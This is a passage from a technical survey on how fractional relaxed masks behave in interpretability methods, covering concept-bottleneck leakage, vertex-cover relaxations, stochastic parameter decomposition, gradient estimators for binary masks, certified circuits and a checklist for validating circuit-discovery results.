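where y is the label, ĉ the soft concepts and c the hard ones. H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, so the formula gives the amount by which the soft values reduce it once the hard values are known.

The test is better when c holds the true concepts rather than the rounded predictions. Suppose a concept is identical to the label, and the model gives it a calibrated probability of 0.6 for blurred photographs and 0.9 for sharp ones. Both round to 1, but the label is 1 in 60 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second. The soft value therefore gives information about the label that the rounded prediction lacks, even though it expresses only uncertainty about the concept. It adds nothing once the true concept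 is known, because the concept is identical to the label.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a method meant to keep this uncertainty while removing the leakage. The method runs the concept network several times with different units switched off at random, rounds the concepts in each run, and averages the results. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent on datasets with irrelevant concepts, as it should, and rose again on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered. The average is still fractional, so some leakage could return, but it didn't in those tests.

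A low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts explain the predictions. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Is leakage always bad?

Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed models in 2022 that predict the label from rounded concepts. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), they added a side channel for information that the named concepts leave out, to recover some of the accuracy lost by rounding. The side channel is also binary. They also let each concept prediction depend on the others, so that the model could use correlations between concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that the side channel makes the model harder to interpret and correct. However, the side channel keeps the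 unexplained information separate from the named concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign. Real datasets rarely have a concept for everything that matters, so a model without leakage may be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to predict well after a person has set all the concepts to their true values, and reports that leaky models can then remain accurate and respond properly to corrections.

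This is a good argument for a model whose users mainly want to correct it, but it is less convincing for users who want an explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with missing concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But a hard model without a side channel computes its label only from the listed concepts, so a user can reconstruct the prediction, even if it is often wrong.

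Mahinpei and colleagues use the difference between soft and hard accuracy as a diagnostic. If soft concepts predict the label much better than hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant, or an expert may need to divide them into more specific ones.

### Vertex cover

In the vertex cover problem, fractional solutions come with a guarantee. The task is to choose as few points (vertices) of a graph as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. The relaxation gives each vertex v a value x_v of at least 0, requires x_u + x_v ≥ 1 for every link between u and v, and minimizes the sum of the values. The relaxation is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, although finding the smallest cover is NP-hard.

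George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter proved in 1975 that the relaxation of minimum vertex cover always has an optimal solution that uses only the values 0, ½ and 1. They also proved that, for any such solution, some smallest cover includes all the vertices at 1 and none of those at 0, so only the vertices at ½ remain to be decided. *CASP* (2026) restates both results.

Take a triangle with corners A, B and C, and a fourth vertex D linked only to A. The links BC and AD have no vertex in common, so B + C and A + D must each be at least 1, and the total is at least 2. A total of exactly 2 requires both sums to equal 1. We can now check each value of A:

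- If A is 0, its links force B and C to be 1, so B + C is too large.
- If A is ½, then B and C must be at least ½, so B, C and D are all ½.
- If A is 1, then D is 0, and B and C can be ½ and ½, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1.

That leaves four optimal solutions with these values:

| A | B | C | D | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | Nothing |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | Some smallest cover contains A and not D |
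| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A and B form a smallest cover |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A and C form a smallest cover |

The only covers with two vertices are AB and AC, so the guarantees hold. In the third row, B has the value 1 but the cover AC doesn't contain it, which is why the theorem includes the phrase "some smallest cover".

A value of ½ can mean different things. In the first row, A has this value even though every smallest cover contains A. In the second row, B and C have it because they are interchangeable. *Branch-and-Reduce Exponential/FPT Algorithms in Practice* (2014) avoids much of this ambiguity by computing an optimal solution with as few values of ½ as possible.

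The proof of the guarantee relies on the relaxed solution being optimal. *Approximately* (2023) starts with any smallest cover, removes the vertices at 0 and adds those at 1. The result is still a cover, because a vertex at 0 can be linked only to vertices at 1. It is also no larger than the original. If the swap added more vertices than it removed, we could slightly lower the relaxed values of the added vertices and raise those of the removed ones by the same amount. Every link would still be covered, but the total would be smaller, which is impossible because the relaxed solution is optimal.

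This argument works only when the cost is linear and each condition involves only two vertices. A circuit's loss has neither property, since many components can interact nonlinearly. For masks that blend activations, no such guarantee holds in general. In the two-component example, the relaxed optimum assigns exactly 0 to a component of the unique best circuit.

The property is rare even among closely related linear programs. In *Persistency of Linear Programming Relaxations for the Stable Set Problem*, Rodríguez-Heck, Stickler and colleagues (2019) studied the problem of finding a largest set of vertices with no links between them, which are the vertices outside a smallest cover. They proved that, under mild conditions, any other linear relaxation of this problem that has the property on every graph must have no relaxation gap. So a researcher can't assume that the 0s and 1s from a different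 relaxation are trustworthy, even for the same problem.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changes what a fractional value means. To address the problem of the wrong unit, its method, SPD, learns to express each of a network's weight matrices as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. A small network then predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input.

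The importance isn't used directly as the mask. SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

which can be anything from g to 1. Training penalizes changes in the model's output under these random masks, and also penalizes high importances. An ordinary mask value of 0.4 means that the model works with the component at 40 percent strength. An importance of 0.4 means that it should work at any strength from 40 to 100 percent.

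In SPD, a component that helps only at reduced strength can't score well with an importance of 0.4, because the random mask will often be higher. In the two-component example, where the full output is 2 − 1, the output stays exactly at 1 only if both components have an importance of 1. A circuit search may drop two components that cancel out, since dropping both leaves the output unchanged, but SPD has to count both as important because dropping only one would change it.

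Random masks also prevent a failure that *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes. With fixed masks, training could produce many specialized subcomponents and an importance network that switches on the right one for each input. The decomposition could then reproduce the original model's outputs without reflecting how the model computes them. Random masks sometimes turn the inactive subcomponents partly on, which would disrupt the output.

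Interchangeable components can receive fractional importances. Suppose the output is m₁ + m₂, capped at 1, so either component alone is enough. Importances of (1, 0) and (½, ½) both keep the output at 1 under every allowed mask. SPD's penalty sums gᵖ over the importances g, so it is lower for (1, 0) when p is below 1. When p = 2, it is lower for (½, ½), at 0.5 instead of 1. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* lists redundant parts as an open question for the method.

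### Tests and criticism of SPD

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In two networks that squeeze many features into fewer dimensions, the subcomponents pointed in the correct directions and were almost exactly the correct size, whereas an earlier method had made them about 10 percent too small. In a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, SPD found one subcomponent of the input matrix for each function. When the penalty on importance was too strong, the importances of necessary subcomponents fell far below 1 and the errors grew. A fractional importance can therefore indicate a badly chosen penalty.

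Some of this evidence has weakened. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that the 100-function network performs well because of an unintended mixing of inputs in its training labels, which makes the network a less clear test of whether a method finds the right mechanisms. SPD had also split one mechanism into too many pieces when the penalty was too strong, but Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this mostly disappeared when they stopped the masks from going below 0. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 Small on two sentences. It warns that when a decomposition needs only a small part of the model, training can write new computation into the unused parts.

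The 2026 successor, VPD, also searches for the most damaging masks that the importances allow. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters and measured the loss under different masks:

| Mask | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| Random, between the importance and 1 | 2.84 |
| 1 if the importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 |
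| The importance itself | 2.99 |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 |

Rounding every positive importance up to 1 gives a lower loss than using the importances themselves as masks, while rounding at a threshold of 0.5 gives a higher loss. This fits the importances' meaning as lower limits, since only rounding up stays within the allowed range. All of the masks still harm the model, though. The original model had a loss of 2.94 after only about 12 percent of its training compute.

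The lower limits also aren't reliable under every mask. A search for a damaging mask reached a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but not complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts that the model barely uses. They think the masks from ordinary circuit searches are very unlikely to pass such a test.

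Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, question whether the subcomponents themselves are meaningful, since a weight matrix has many possible decompositions. They gave a language model four examples that activated one subcomponent and one example from another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The success rate for VPD was 37 percent on GPT-2 Small, 20 percent on Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent on Qwen-3-8B. Their own method, which uses on-off gates and ties each subcomponent to a feature of the activations, reached 57 to 68 percent. They decomposed only one matrix in each model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole small model, so the comparison may put VPD at a disadvantage. The comparison also doesn't show that fractional importances caused VPD's poor results, because the two methods differ in several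 other ways.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest moving further from yes-or-no decisions. A network could predict how detailed a description must be to warrant including a given subcomponent, rather than predicting the subcomponent's importance. A short description would then contain only the subcomponents with the largest effects, and a longer one would add the rest in order.

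## How can the gap be narrowed, and how should a result be checked?

Several training methods can push mask values to 0 or 1, and each can remove the rounding gap. But a mask of only 0s and 1s can still select a bad circuit, as the two-component model shows for every remedy below. In that model, the components contribute 2 and −1, and the target sum is 1. Keeping both gives a loss of 0.2, but the best blended mask, (0.4875, 0), rounds to the empty circuit, which has a loss of 1.

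### Penalties on in-between values

The most direct remedy is to add a loss term that is zero only when the relaxed value is 0 or 1. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) uses masks to select the pixels that an image classifier needs for its decision. It penalizes each mask value m by |m − m²|, which peaks at 0.25 when m is 0.5. The penalty has an exact gradient, so it adds no noise, but the result depends on the penalty's weight. Across five of the paper's example images, that weight ranges from 0.3 to 3, and the weight on the mask's size ranges from 5.3 to 80.

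Suppose we add this penalty to the two-component model with weight μ. The half-open mask then costs about 0.05 + 0.25μ, while the correct circuit still costs 0.2, so the correct circuit becomes the optimum once μ exceeds about 0.6. But a run that has already settled at (0.4875, 0) won't get there. As μ rises, the second entry stays at 0, and the best value for the first is

(3.9 − μ)/(8 − 2μ),

which falls to 0.45 at μ = 3 and to 0 at μ = 3.9. The run ends at the empty circuit with no rounding gap. The penalty pushes each value toward its nearer end, much as a threshold of 0.5 would.

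### Lowering the temperature

A temperature schedule, such as the one in continuous sparsification, sets each mask value to σ(βs) and raises β during training. σ(βs) can still take every value between 0 and 1 at any β, so the schedule doesn't change which mask is best. In the two-component model, gradient descent can hold the first gate at 0.4875 by moving s to −0.05/β, which is −0.00025 at β = 200.

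As the schedule raises β, the gate becomes hard to hold at 0.4875. The curvature of the loss in s grows in proportion to β², from 0.5 at β = 1 to about 20,000 at β = 200. Plain gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if its step size is below 2 divided by the curvature, so the limit falls from 4 to 0.0001. With larger steps, the gate jumps away and may get stuck where the sigmoid is flat. Whether it ends up near 0 or 1 can then depend on the step size rather than on which circuit is better.

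Waiting to fix a choice until it looks settled doesn't reliably help either. In one of Gerlach's logic gate networks, fixing each unit once its mixture had stopped changing gave 64.1 percent accuracy, no better than rounding after training.

*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses a low temperature in the forward pass, which makes the choices nearly discrete, and a high temperature in the backward pass, which spreads the gradient over all the options. In logic gate networks, this led to more even use of the 16 operations than the other methods compared. Even use shows that the search didn't settle on a few operations, but it doesn't show that the final choices were good.

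### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator runs the model only on rounded masks, but it updates the hidden continuous values with the slope of the blended loss. This table compares that slope with the real change in loss from keeping a component instead of dropping it. A negative number favors keeping the component:

| Current circuit | Slope, first | Real change, first | Slope, second | Real change, second |
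|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.9 | +0.1 | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| First only | +4.1 | +0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Second only | −7.9 | −3.9 | +4.1 | +3.1 |
| Both | +0.1 | −3.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

At the correct circuit, the squared error is flat and only the size penalty remains, so both slopes are +0.1 and both hidden values fall until a gate closes. With plain gradient steps, the first gate then keeps flipping, because the gradient pushes it strongly toward opening when it is closed and toward closing when it is open. The second gate eventually closes for good. In the long run, the pushes on the first gate balance when it is open 48.75 percent of the time, since 0.4875 × 4.1 = 0.5125 × 3.9. The time-averaged mask is therefore (0.4875, 0), the same as the blended optimum. Training returns either the empty circuit or the first component alone, depending on when it stops.

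This kind of oscillation also occurs in real networks. Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, study networks whose weights can take only a few values. They describe the estimator as cheap and usually good enough, but biased and sometimes wrong about the direction. The alternative they consider shifts all the hidden values by a small random vector u, measures the loss, shifts them the opposite way and measures it again. The gradient estimate is

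u · (L(θ + εu) − L(θ − εu)) / 2ε,

where θ holds the hidden values, L is the loss after rounding and ε is the size of the shift. Averaged over many draws of u, this gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the rounded loss. A single draw is very noisy, and averaging n draws takes 2n runs of the model.

Yang and Aamodt combine the two by including the straight-through direction in the random shift. Training relies on that direction at first and gradually adds more randomness. Because the method measures the loss on both sides, it gives almost no weight to a direction that doesn't affect the loss and reverses one that points backward. With one draw per step, it needs two extra forward passes. For the same number of steps, accuracy rose by 1 to 8 percent on small image transformers and by 1 to 2 percent on two convolutional networks. Yang and Aamodt trained weights, not masks, so the size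 of the improvement may not carry over to circuits.

### Unbiased estimates for binary masks

In a sampling relaxation, the slope of the expected loss with respect to a gate's probability p of being open is the average loss with the gate open minus the average loss with it closed. If p = σ(a), the slope with respect to a is that difference times p(1 − p).

In *Active Data Acquisition with Side Information via Discrete Diffusion Priors*, Vuong and Nguyen (2026) used this formula to check two gradient estimators. They trained a network to choose which pixels of an image to measure so that a frozen model could fill in the rest. They computed a reference gradient by flipping one pixel at a time, then measured its cosine similarity with each estimate. A straight-through method with Gumbel noise scored between −0.73 and −0.97, so its estimates pointed almost opposite to the reference. An unbiased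 estimator called DisARM scored 0.94 to 0.99 with the same amount of computation.

The straight-through method never produced masks that beat random ones on the training objective. When a tenth of the pixels were measured, digits reconstructed with DisARM masks had 23.0 wrong pixels on average, compared with 46.7 for random masks. In the two-component model, the straight-through slopes at the correct circuit (0.1, 0.1) are also opposite in sign to the real changes (−3.9, −0.9), with a cosine similarity of −0.85.

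DisARM runs the model on pairs of masks drawn so that a gate open in one tends to be closed in the other, then attributes the difference in loss to the gates that differ. When both probabilities in the two-component model are one half, each pair is either "both" with "none" or "first only" with "second only". For the second component, the first kind of pair gives an effect of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and the second gives 4.1 − 1.1 = +3. The average, 1.1, is correct, but half of the estimates have the wrong sign.

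The noise in DisARM's gradient estimates is likely to be worse with more gates, because every gate that differs between its two samples gets the same loss difference. Vuong and Nguyen tested it on masks of 1,024 pixels and averaged over many images at each step. Li and Janson had over 32,000 edges, and their uniform gradient sampling reduces the noise but may introduce bias. DisARM's success on pixels therefore doesn't show that it would work on edges.

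| Remedy | Loss it lowers | Error in the gradient | What can remain | Result in the two-component model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on in-between values | Blended loss plus the penalty | None | Training gap, from settling at a bad corner | Empty circuit, if the penalty rises after the mask has settled |
| Lower temperature | Blended loss | None, but the slope can vanish | Relaxation gap, and a rounding gap if a gate stays partly open | First gate stays at 0.4875 or jumps to one side |
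| Straight-through estimator | Aims at the loss of the rounded circuit | Biased, with little noise | Discrete optimality gap | Alternates between "none" and "first only" |
| Unbiased estimator | Average loss of sampled circuits | Unbiased but noisy | Training gap, from local minima | "Both" or "none", depending on the start |

Gao and colleagues' circuits show that a binary mask isn't necessarily minimal. Their search often left in nodes that had almost no effect on the loss, and they removed these by hand. For the bracket-counting circuit, they also removed some redundant nodes and rescaled others to compensate. A binary mask can't rescale nodes, so the search couldn't have returned the circuit they describe.

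### Swapping components after training

Researchers can also test small changes to the rounded mask on the real discrete loss. Vuong and Nguyen did this for MRI scans, where the mask selects which rows of the scanner's frequency data to measure. They used the gradient to pick candidate swaps between measured and unmeasured rows, and kept a swap only if it improved an exact evaluation on the training scans. With a quarter of the rows measured, the reconstruction error was 0.0239, compared with 0.0247 for a standard random pattern and 0.0276 for an established method that trains a relaxed mask. The search stopped after at most 11 swaps, and more than half of its gain came from starting with a good random pattern.

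The starting point also matters in the two-component model. A threshold of 0.4 gives the circuit "first only", and the best single change is then to add the second component, which lowers the loss from 1.1 to 0.2 and gives the correct circuit. A threshold of 0.5 gives the empty circuit, which has a lower loss than "first only", but a search over single changes stops there because none of them improves it.

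Searches that only remove components can also stop while unnecessary ones remain. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. For positive x, removing any one term changes the output, but removing the first two together does not. Testing the removal of pairs would reveal this. Such a test is feasible for a finished circuit, since one with 385 edges has 73,920 pairs of edges, whereas the whole of GPT-2 Small has about 500 million.

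### Choosing edges from importance scores

Attribution methods usually score the edges and then select a circuit with a greedy rule. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) replaces that rule with integer linear programming, which finds the set of edges with the highest total score, subject to a limit on the number of edges and a requirement that every component in the circuit have both an incoming and an outgoing edge.

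Integer programming was much better than the greedy rule at raising the total score, but its circuits were not much more faithful. On the validation data, integer programming alone came closer to the full model than the greedy rule did in three of six combinations of model and task. It did better in two of six on the benchmark's other metric, which rewards high task performance. On the test data, integer programming combined with other changes beat the greedy rule in four of six on both metrics, mostly by small margins. It also becomes slow as the number of edges grows.

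Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the scores don't match the edges' true importance. A sum of separate scores also can't account for how edges work together. In the two-component model, integrated gradients attributes a decrease of 2 in squared error to the first component and an increase of 1 to the second. After the size penalty, their scores are 1.9 and −1.1. The total score is highest when only the first component is kept, so an exact solver would always choose that option, even though its loss of 1.1 is worse than the loss from keeping nothing.

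They also recomputed the scores on ten random resamples of the data. In GPT-2 Small, 9.1 percent of the edges with non-negligible scores changed sign, so a single run couldn't show whether those edges helped or hurt. Filtering out edges with unstable scores improved the performance metric in all six combinations but made the circuits less faithful to the full model in four. The unstable edges may be part of how the model behaves even when they don't help with the task.

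### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from February 2026 prove properties of circuits. Hadad and colleagues use verification software, which can bound a network's output over a whole region of inputs. With it, they certify that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's output for every image in a small region around the chosen ones. A second certificate covers the values that replace the dropped components.

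They compared certified circuits with ones that a greedy search had tested only on sampled images. The components are neurons for the digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets:

| Dataset | Sampled search: circuits that hold across the region | Average size | Certified search: average size | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
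| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold across the chosen regions by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling. However, the sampled search is faster, taking less than a second on average. The networks tested are also small vision networks, and current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models. The certificate doesn't cover images outside the chosen regions.

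The same paper gives a way to bound how much larger a circuit is than the smallest valid one. Suppose removing a group of components always breaks the match with the full network. Every valid circuit must then contain at least one member of that group. Given many such groups, a solver can compute the smallest set that includes a member of each, and no valid circuit can be smaller than that set. In some runs, the greedy circuit was exactly that size, which proves that no smaller valid circuit exists.

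This argument holds only if adding components never breaks a valid circuit. The two-component model fails this condition if we accept any output within 1 of the target. The empty circuit passes with an output of 0, but adding the second component gives −1, which fails. Hadad and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a circuit to work for every replacement value the network could produce, including mixtures from different inputs. Restoring a component then gives it a value the certificate already covers.

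Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples. They delete each example with a set probability, run a circuit search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is in the circuit if nearly all the runs select it and out if nearly all reject it. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves the component out. The decisions provably stay the same after up to

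r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where p is the deletion probability and τ is the required share of runs. The guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence. For the main vision experiments, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so r is only 1. The largest r they report is 59, which at the same τ would require deleting about 99 percent of the examples in each run.

The method works with GPT-2 Small and large image classifiers. Running it 1,000 times took about 2.4 times as long as running it once, because the searches reuse their calculations for each example. Mask training has to start over on every new dataset, so 1,000 runs of Edge Pruning at 46 minutes each would take about 32 days.

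On indirect object identification, the certified circuit was as accurate as the uncertified one and had 58 percent fewer edges. The vision results are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues test the circuit for each class only on images of that class. A "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would be 100 percent accurate on this test. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94 percent accurate, compared with 7 percent for the full model.

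### A checking procedure

These checks go from cheap to expensive, with two for particular uses at the end:

1. **Report the soft and rounded scores side by side, with the size after rounding.** The difference is the rounding gap. Size matters because Vuong and Nguyen's sampled masks kept 18.7 percent of the pixels when the target was 10 percent, which accounted for most of their apparent advantage.
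2. **Show the distribution of mask values.** Two masks can lose equally little in rounding even if one has thousands of undecided entries, and for those entries the threshold decides what the circuit contains.
3. **Vary the threshold.** An edge that appears at 0.4 and disappears at 0.6 is weak evidence about the model.
4. **Repeat the search with different seeds, starting points and samples of the data.** Different answers with similar scores mean that the score doesn't identify one circuit.
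5. **Compare with random circuits of the same size.** If they score as well, the replacement values or the sheer number of edges may explain the result.
6. **Try single additions, removals and swaps.** Any improvement proves that the circuit wasn't optimal. Where components may cancel, try pairs too.
7. **On small models, try every circuit.** This measures the discrete optimality gap directly. Twenty components give about a million circuits, which takes three hours at 10 milliseconds each.
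8. **For concept erasure, train a new predictor after rounding.** The predictor used during training may fail only because it hasn't adapted to the latest projection.
9. **For prompts, run the text itself.** The score of a soft prompt doesn't show how well its nearest words work.

The first seven apply to the two-component model. The table covers two ways of arriving at the empty circuit, by rounding the blended mask and by getting stuck in the sampling relaxation:

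| Check | Blended mask, rounded from (0.4875, 0) | Sampled mask, stuck at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft and rounded scores | Catches it: 0.049 and 1 | Misses it: 1 and 1 |
| Distribution of values | Catches it: one of two entries is near 0.5 | Misses it: both are 0 |
| Different thresholds | Catches it: the answer changes to "first only" | Misses it: the answer stays the same |
| Different starting points | Misses it: every run finds the same mask | Catches it if some runs start with higher probabilities |
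| Random circuits of equal size | Misses it: there is only one empty circuit | Misses it for the same reason |
| Single changes | Misses it from "none", catches it from "first only" | Misses it |
| Every circuit | Catches it: "both" has a loss of 0.2 | Catches it |

Comparing the selected circuit with random circuits of the same size would be misleading even with a threshold of 0.4. The selected circuit, "first only", has a loss of 1.1, and the only other circuit of that size has a loss of 4.1, so the wrong circuit looks good. In a large model, a researcher can't try every circuit but can try every combination of a few undecided edges, and fifteen such edges give 32,768 circuits. Even this search would fail in the two-component model, because only the first component's mask value is undecided, and the mistake also involves the second, whose value is exactly 0.
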